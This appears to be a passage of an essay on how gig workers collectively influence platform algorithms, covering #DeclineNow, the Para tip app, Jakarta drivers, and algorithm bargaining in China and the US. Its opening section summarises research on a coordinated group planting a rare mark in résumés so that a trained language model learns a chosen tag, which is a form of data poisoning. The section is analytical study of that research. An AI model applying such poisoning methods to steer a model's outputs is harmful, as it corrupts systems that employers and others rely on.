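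*Performative Prediction* (2023) states the main result in its simplest form:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

Here α is the share of people who belong to the group, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. S(α) is the chance that the software gives the desired tag to a randomly chosen résumé once someone adds the mark to it.

A small group can succeed if it picks a rare enough mark. Suppose 100 of 10,000 freelancers join, so α is 1 per cent, and the mark appears in one ordinary résumé in 10,000. About one of the 9,900 people outside the group will use the mark by chance, compared with all 100 members. Software that follows the evidence will therefore respond to the mark as the members intend, and the formula guarantees success at least 99 per cent of the time. If one ordinary résumé in 200 contained the mark, the guarantee would fall to about 50 per cent.

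The formula assumes that the software learns perfectly from the data. Hardt and colleagues also analysed software that learns imperfectly, and corrected that part of the mathematics in 2024. They tested the idea on almost 30,000 real résumés by training a language model more than 2,000 times. Fewer than a hundred altered résumés gave near-perfect success when members could change both the résumé and the skill label, but it took a few hundred when they could change only the résumé. The position of the mark in the résumé hardly mattered. Members needed fewer people when the model was better trained.

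A tag is worth having only if it brings in work. *Performative Prediction* shows that members' average earnings rise by at least S(α) times the value of the tag, so in the first example a tag worth $200 a month would raise them by at least $198 a month. This assumes the tag's value is fixed, but if clients have a limited amount of work, the tag will be worth less as more freelancers get it.

Groups can also interfere with each other. In one experiment in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on its own succeeded only about 25 per cent of the time when a second group was trying to influence the model.

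Drivers would find this harder than freelancers do, because adding a rare character to a résumé is free, while a driver who refuses a £9 trip to influence the software's forecasts loses £9. Who benefits would depend on how the platform forecasts whether drivers will accept a trip. If it makes one forecast for all drivers, refusals by some could raise offers to everyone. If it makes a separate forecast for each driver, only those who refuse could expect better offers, and the platform might send those trips to somebody else. Nobody is known to have tested this on a ride-hailing platform.

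### #DeclineNow

The best-known attempt to raise pay by refusing jobs together began when Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that the app offered declined orders to other couriers for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7. When Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) described the campaign, the group had 40,000 members and DoorDash's minimum was $3.

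When a courier refuses an order, its pay rises for whoever is offered it next, usually someone else. Suppose the app offers each order to a random idle courier, starting at $4 and adding 25 cents after each refusal. Members accept nothing below $7, while other couriers accept anything. An order reaches $7 only after twelve refusals in a row. If half the idle couriers are members, this happens about once in 4,000 orders, and the average order pays $4.25.

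If nine in ten couriers are members, 28 per cent of orders reach $7 and the average rises to $5.61. But the remaining tenth, who accept anything, would take three-quarters of the orders if they had time for them all. Members would then earn about half as much as when everybody accepted $4. Couriers as a group gain, but each member would earn more by leaving the campaign while the others kept refusing low offers.

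The temptation is weaker when couriers are scarce. Once all the non-members are busy, orders circulate among members until the pay reaches $7. A courier who is the only one free can keep refusing until the pay is high enough. So the campaign needs either a great many members or very few idle couriers, and a platform can undermine it by recruiting more couriers. Dubal told Bloomberg News that companies offer bonuses to new drivers, who know nothing of the campaign and act like strike-breakers. She had found that drivers who tried such strategies were "always really disappointed in the end".

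#DeclineNow tried to hold its members together by punishing dissent. Moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator, Josie Lindström, said she had suspended hundreds. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," she told Bloomberg News, though she later left because of the group's toxic atmosphere. DoorDash had an incentive on the other side. It gave couriers who accepted at least 70 per cent of offers and met other targets "Top Dasher" status, which came with priority for new orders and let them work when the app was limiting the number of couriers.

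Members said the campaign had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure its effect. The only figures come from an informal test by couriers, reported in VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. Couriers who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour, and those who declined low offers made $21.15, each over a little more than nine hours of work. The selective couriers also drove slightly less. Deducting 57.5 cents a mile for car costs, the tax allowance that #DeclineNow used, leaves about $2 and $11.50 an hour.

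This difference is large, but the test compared selective and unselective couriers working at the same time, so it shows what one courier can gain by being selective, not what the campaign achieved. In the example above, refusing an order was a sacrifice because every order started at the same pay. Real orders vary, and a courier who skips the bad ones is free when a good one appears. Somebody else still has to deliver the bad orders, so the gain would shrink if everyone became selective, unless DoorDash raised its pay. The test also lasted only nine hours, and nothing suggests that the couriers were assigned at random.

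A single minimum doesn't suit every courier either. Amy Lee, the courier who published the test results, objected that car costs and the supply of orders vary from place to place. A $7 order may be worth taking for two miles but not for ten.

### Para and the hidden tips

Couriers can choose orders by pay only if they know what each one pays, and DoorDash hid part of that amount. On orders with large tips, the app showed a guaranteed minimum, and the courier saw the rest only after the delivery. An order might show $13 but pay $20. DoorDash told NPR it did this because many drivers repeatedly declined orders without high tips, according to KQED's *Why Some DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike*.

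The data that DoorDash sent to couriers' phones nevertheless included the full tip. An app called Para read this data and showed couriers the tip before they had to decide whether to take the order. DoorDash rewrote its code in July 2021 to block Para, yet by 24 July couriers had downloaded the app 250,000 times, according to Data & Society's *Deliver Us from Tip Theft* (2021). DoorDash accused Para of violating its terms of service and cited privacy and data security. The digital-rights group EFF replied that it was hard to see how telling couriers their own pay endangered anyone's privacy.

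Once DoorDash stopped sending the tip amounts, Para could no longer get them. It switched to estimating them, according to the courier blog EntreCourier. Some couriers then went on strike to demand that DoorDash show them the full amount upfront. Steve Johnson, a Para employee who also delivered for DoorDash, argued in VICE's *No Dasher, No Deliveries* that independent contractors had a right to this information.

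The Para app showed couriers data that DoorDash had hidden from them, but DoorDash was able to hide it again and did so within weeks. There is no known measurement of what couriers earned with the app. Couriers who used it could pick the orders with good tips, but it did not make customers tip more, so some of these couriers' gain probably came at the expense of couriers without it. Couriers as a whole would have gained if DoorDash had been forced to raise its own pay on orders that no courier wanted.

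### Base camps and worker-run platforms

Motorcycle taxi drivers in Jakarta pool knowledge without any special software. They meet at "base camps", often roadside food stalls, where they charge their phones and trade tips. 1619 Education traces the custom to the informal drivers who waited at street corners before apps such as Gojek arrived. Qadri (2023), in *Algorithmized Not Atomized*, calls this "distributed solidarity" and attributes it partly to these older traditions of mutual aid and partly to how the platforms changed where drivers work.

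Drivers in these communities used to queue for passengers, which gave members of the same group similar earnings. MIT GOV/LAB's *Streets Ahead* reports that the apps ended the queue by choosing the driver, and that members now help each other by sharing skills and settling disputes instead. Sharing skills can make each driver better at the job, but it can't even out earnings as the queue did.

Qadri and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Seeing like a Driver/Seeing like a Platform*, contrast drivers' knowledge of Jakarta with the platforms' picture of it, in which drivers are interchangeable dots on a map. They find that the two kinds of knowledge compete but also complement each other. Drivers who know the city can make up for what the map leaves out, which helps both them and the platform, much as the Amazon warehouse workers' tricks sometimes raised output.

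Workers could avoid this problem by running the platform themselves. Small local delivery services already exist across the United States, but most rent their software, mainly from two suppliers, and can't easily adapt it. They also have to persuade customers to install another app. In *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose OpenCourier, a shared technical standard that would let such services exchange orders, delivery histories and couriers' reputations. Couriers could then keep their history and reputation when they moved between services, and researchers could collect pay data from all the services in the same format.

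OpenCourier would also require a service to enter a reason whenever it removed a courier, but that reason could be as vague as the ones drivers got in Seattle. The proposal is a design illustrated with imagined couriers, with no reported users or earnings. It would need enough customers to succeed, and attracting them is also the main obstacle for the local services it is meant to help.

### Agreements in Spain and China

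A formal agreement can change the rules for all workers, including those who would not have joined a campaign. In December 2021, Just Eat's delivery company in Spain signed one with the country's two largest unions. It covered pay and working hours, gave workers' representatives information about the algorithms, and set up a joint committee to discuss them. Just Eat's couriers in Spain were employees, so they could bargain like any other workforce. No known study has separated the effect of the algorithm committee from that of the terms on pay and hours.

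Bargaining over algorithms has taken place on a far larger scale in China. In July 2023, the delivery platform Ele.me, now called Taobao Flash Sale, signed a contract with 175 rider delegates, covering about 3 million couriers. According to TechNode's *Alibaba's Ele.me enhances welfare benefits for 3 million delivery workers* (2023), the contract tied the basic delivery fee to local prices, distance and route difficulty, and Ele.me promised a "reasonable delivery time". In April 2025, Ele.me signed the country's first agreement specifically about algorithms, in Shanghai, and a national one followed in September.

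By 10 November 2026, 18 large platforms in freight, ride-hailing, delivery and parcels had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, as 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, reports. All of them agreed to publish rules on how they assign and price jobs. The other main terms differ by company:

| Company | Changes to pay or penalties | Information and appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale (food delivery) | No deductions for late deliveries | |
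| Lalamove (freight) | Overall commission cut to about 9% | |
| Didi (ride-hailing) | Local hourly minimum wage written into the agreement | |
| T3 (ride-hailing) | Local hourly minimum wage written into the agreement | Answers to drivers' appeals within 72 hours |
| SF Express (parcels) | | 30 days' notice of major changes affecting income |
| ZTO (parcels) | | Review to identify malicious complaints |

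The pay terms could be worth a lot, depending on the details. An hourly minimum does little for a driver if it excludes waiting time. A 9 per cent commission is far below what Uber keeps, but freight platforms have different costs. Yan Tian, a labour law scholar at Peking University, warned against applying the same figure to ride-hailing (陆 and 陈, 2026, *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*).

### What changed for Chinese couriers

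Ending fines for lateness affects the most people and is the only change with published measurements. In some pilot cities, the rate of late orders rose by about 0.8 per cent and complaints fell by 12 per cent, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). The report doesn't name the cities, give the source of the figures or specify whether the 0.8 per cent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 5 per cent of orders had been late before, the new rate could be 5.04 or 5.8 per cent. Either would be a small increase to accept for safer riding, but the figures don't cover accidents or pay.

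Couriers said they felt safer. One, Luo Jiankang, said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another, Huang Lixiang, was usually on time and noticed little difference, but wanted five or ten more minutes for each delivery, which removing the fine doesn't provide. In *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, Li (2025) reports that in Shanghai, Taobao Flash Sale's software now also adjusts the time limits on longer routes, and traffic violations and accidents have declined, but gives no numbers for the decline.

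Both companies replaced fines with points. At Taobao Flash Sale, a courier starts from 70 points, loses at most two for a late delivery and earns a bonus above 75. Late deliveries can therefore still cost a courier money if they lead to a lost bonus. Meituan sends couriers to training or suspends them from taking orders if they have too few points. A suspension could cost a courier more than the old fine, but it follows repeated lateness rather than one delivery delayed by a slow lift.

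It is also hard to tell how much of this was due to bargaining. Meituan began replacing fines in 2022 and announced in August 2025 that it would abolish them by the end of that year, but the official guidelines on negotiating algorithms came only in March 2026. Public anger and pressure from regulators had been building since a 2020 magazine investigation into couriers' working conditions. The agreements may have mattered most by making the change binding on competitors. 王 (2026) argues in *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* that platforms had held back because whoever reformed first would lose out.

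Limits on hours have a clearer cost for workers. Meituan's app logs couriers off after 12 hours of deliveries in a day. *防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (姜 and 甘, 2026) describes a courier, Wan Denghui, whom the app had logged off more than 200 times in just over a year. He said he was less tired, but he had been working those hours because he needed the money. A courier like him can work fewer hours without losing income only if pay per hour rises.

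The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which negotiated these agreements, is the official union, and workers can't choose an independent one. In the subtitle of *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), China Labour Bulletin accused it of being stuck in formalism. In the state newspaper's report *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* (China Daily, 2025), the chairman of Ele.me's union thanks couriers on behalf of the company, although his union is supposed to represent them in bargaining with it. According to the same report, front-line workers made up more than 80 per cent of the negotiators in Shanghai. Yan sees an advantage in bargaining through industry-wide unions, since workers change platforms too often to organise within a single platform.

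China's central authorities strengthened the union's position in 2026. Platforms must now negotiate over their algorithms if a union asks, and supply the information needed for the talks, according to The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*. It is unclear how the government will enforce this, and platforms largely ignored the spirit of earlier guidelines from 2021. The agreements cover 25 million workers, a minority of the more than 84 million in China's new forms of employment. 王 doubts that signed terms will reach everyone who works through subcontractors. For those workers, an app's actual prices and appeal decisions will show whether the terms are being applied.

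### A path to a union in the United States

American drivers face a legal obstacle that employees don't. Antitrust law generally forbids independent businesses to agree on prices, and platforms treat their drivers as independent businesses. A pact like #DeclineNow, to refuse every order below $7, could look like price-fixing, although no known case has tested it. When Seattle tried to let drivers bargain collectively, a federal appeals court allowed an antitrust challenge to proceed in 2018, because the state had neither clearly authorised the arrangement nor supervised it. The European Commission issued more permissive guidelines in 2022, which let many self-employed platform workers bargain collectively over their working conditions.

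Massachusetts, California and Illinois have since passed laws that give ride-hailing drivers a way to unionise. Massachusetts voters approved theirs in November 2024, California passed its law in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed one in August 2026. State authorisation is meant to overcome the problem Seattle had. There is no known evidence yet that any of the three laws has changed drivers' pay.

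A union first needs a way to reach drivers, who have no shared workplace. In Massachusetts, an organisation with the support of 5 per cent of active drivers can get a list of names and contact details, and one with 25 per cent can seek to bargain for them all. The list does not include records of offers or fares. To negotiate over the algorithm, the union would have to win access to those records in bargaining or collect them from its members, as Worker Info Exchange did in Britain.

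Drivers who organise also risk losing their accounts. Tia Koonse of the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Economic Hardship Reporting Project that a company might remove a driver for organising, and that one such case could frighten everyone else into stopping. The Illinois law gives drivers a path to union representation when they contest a removal, so a driver removed for collecting signatures would not have to appeal alone.
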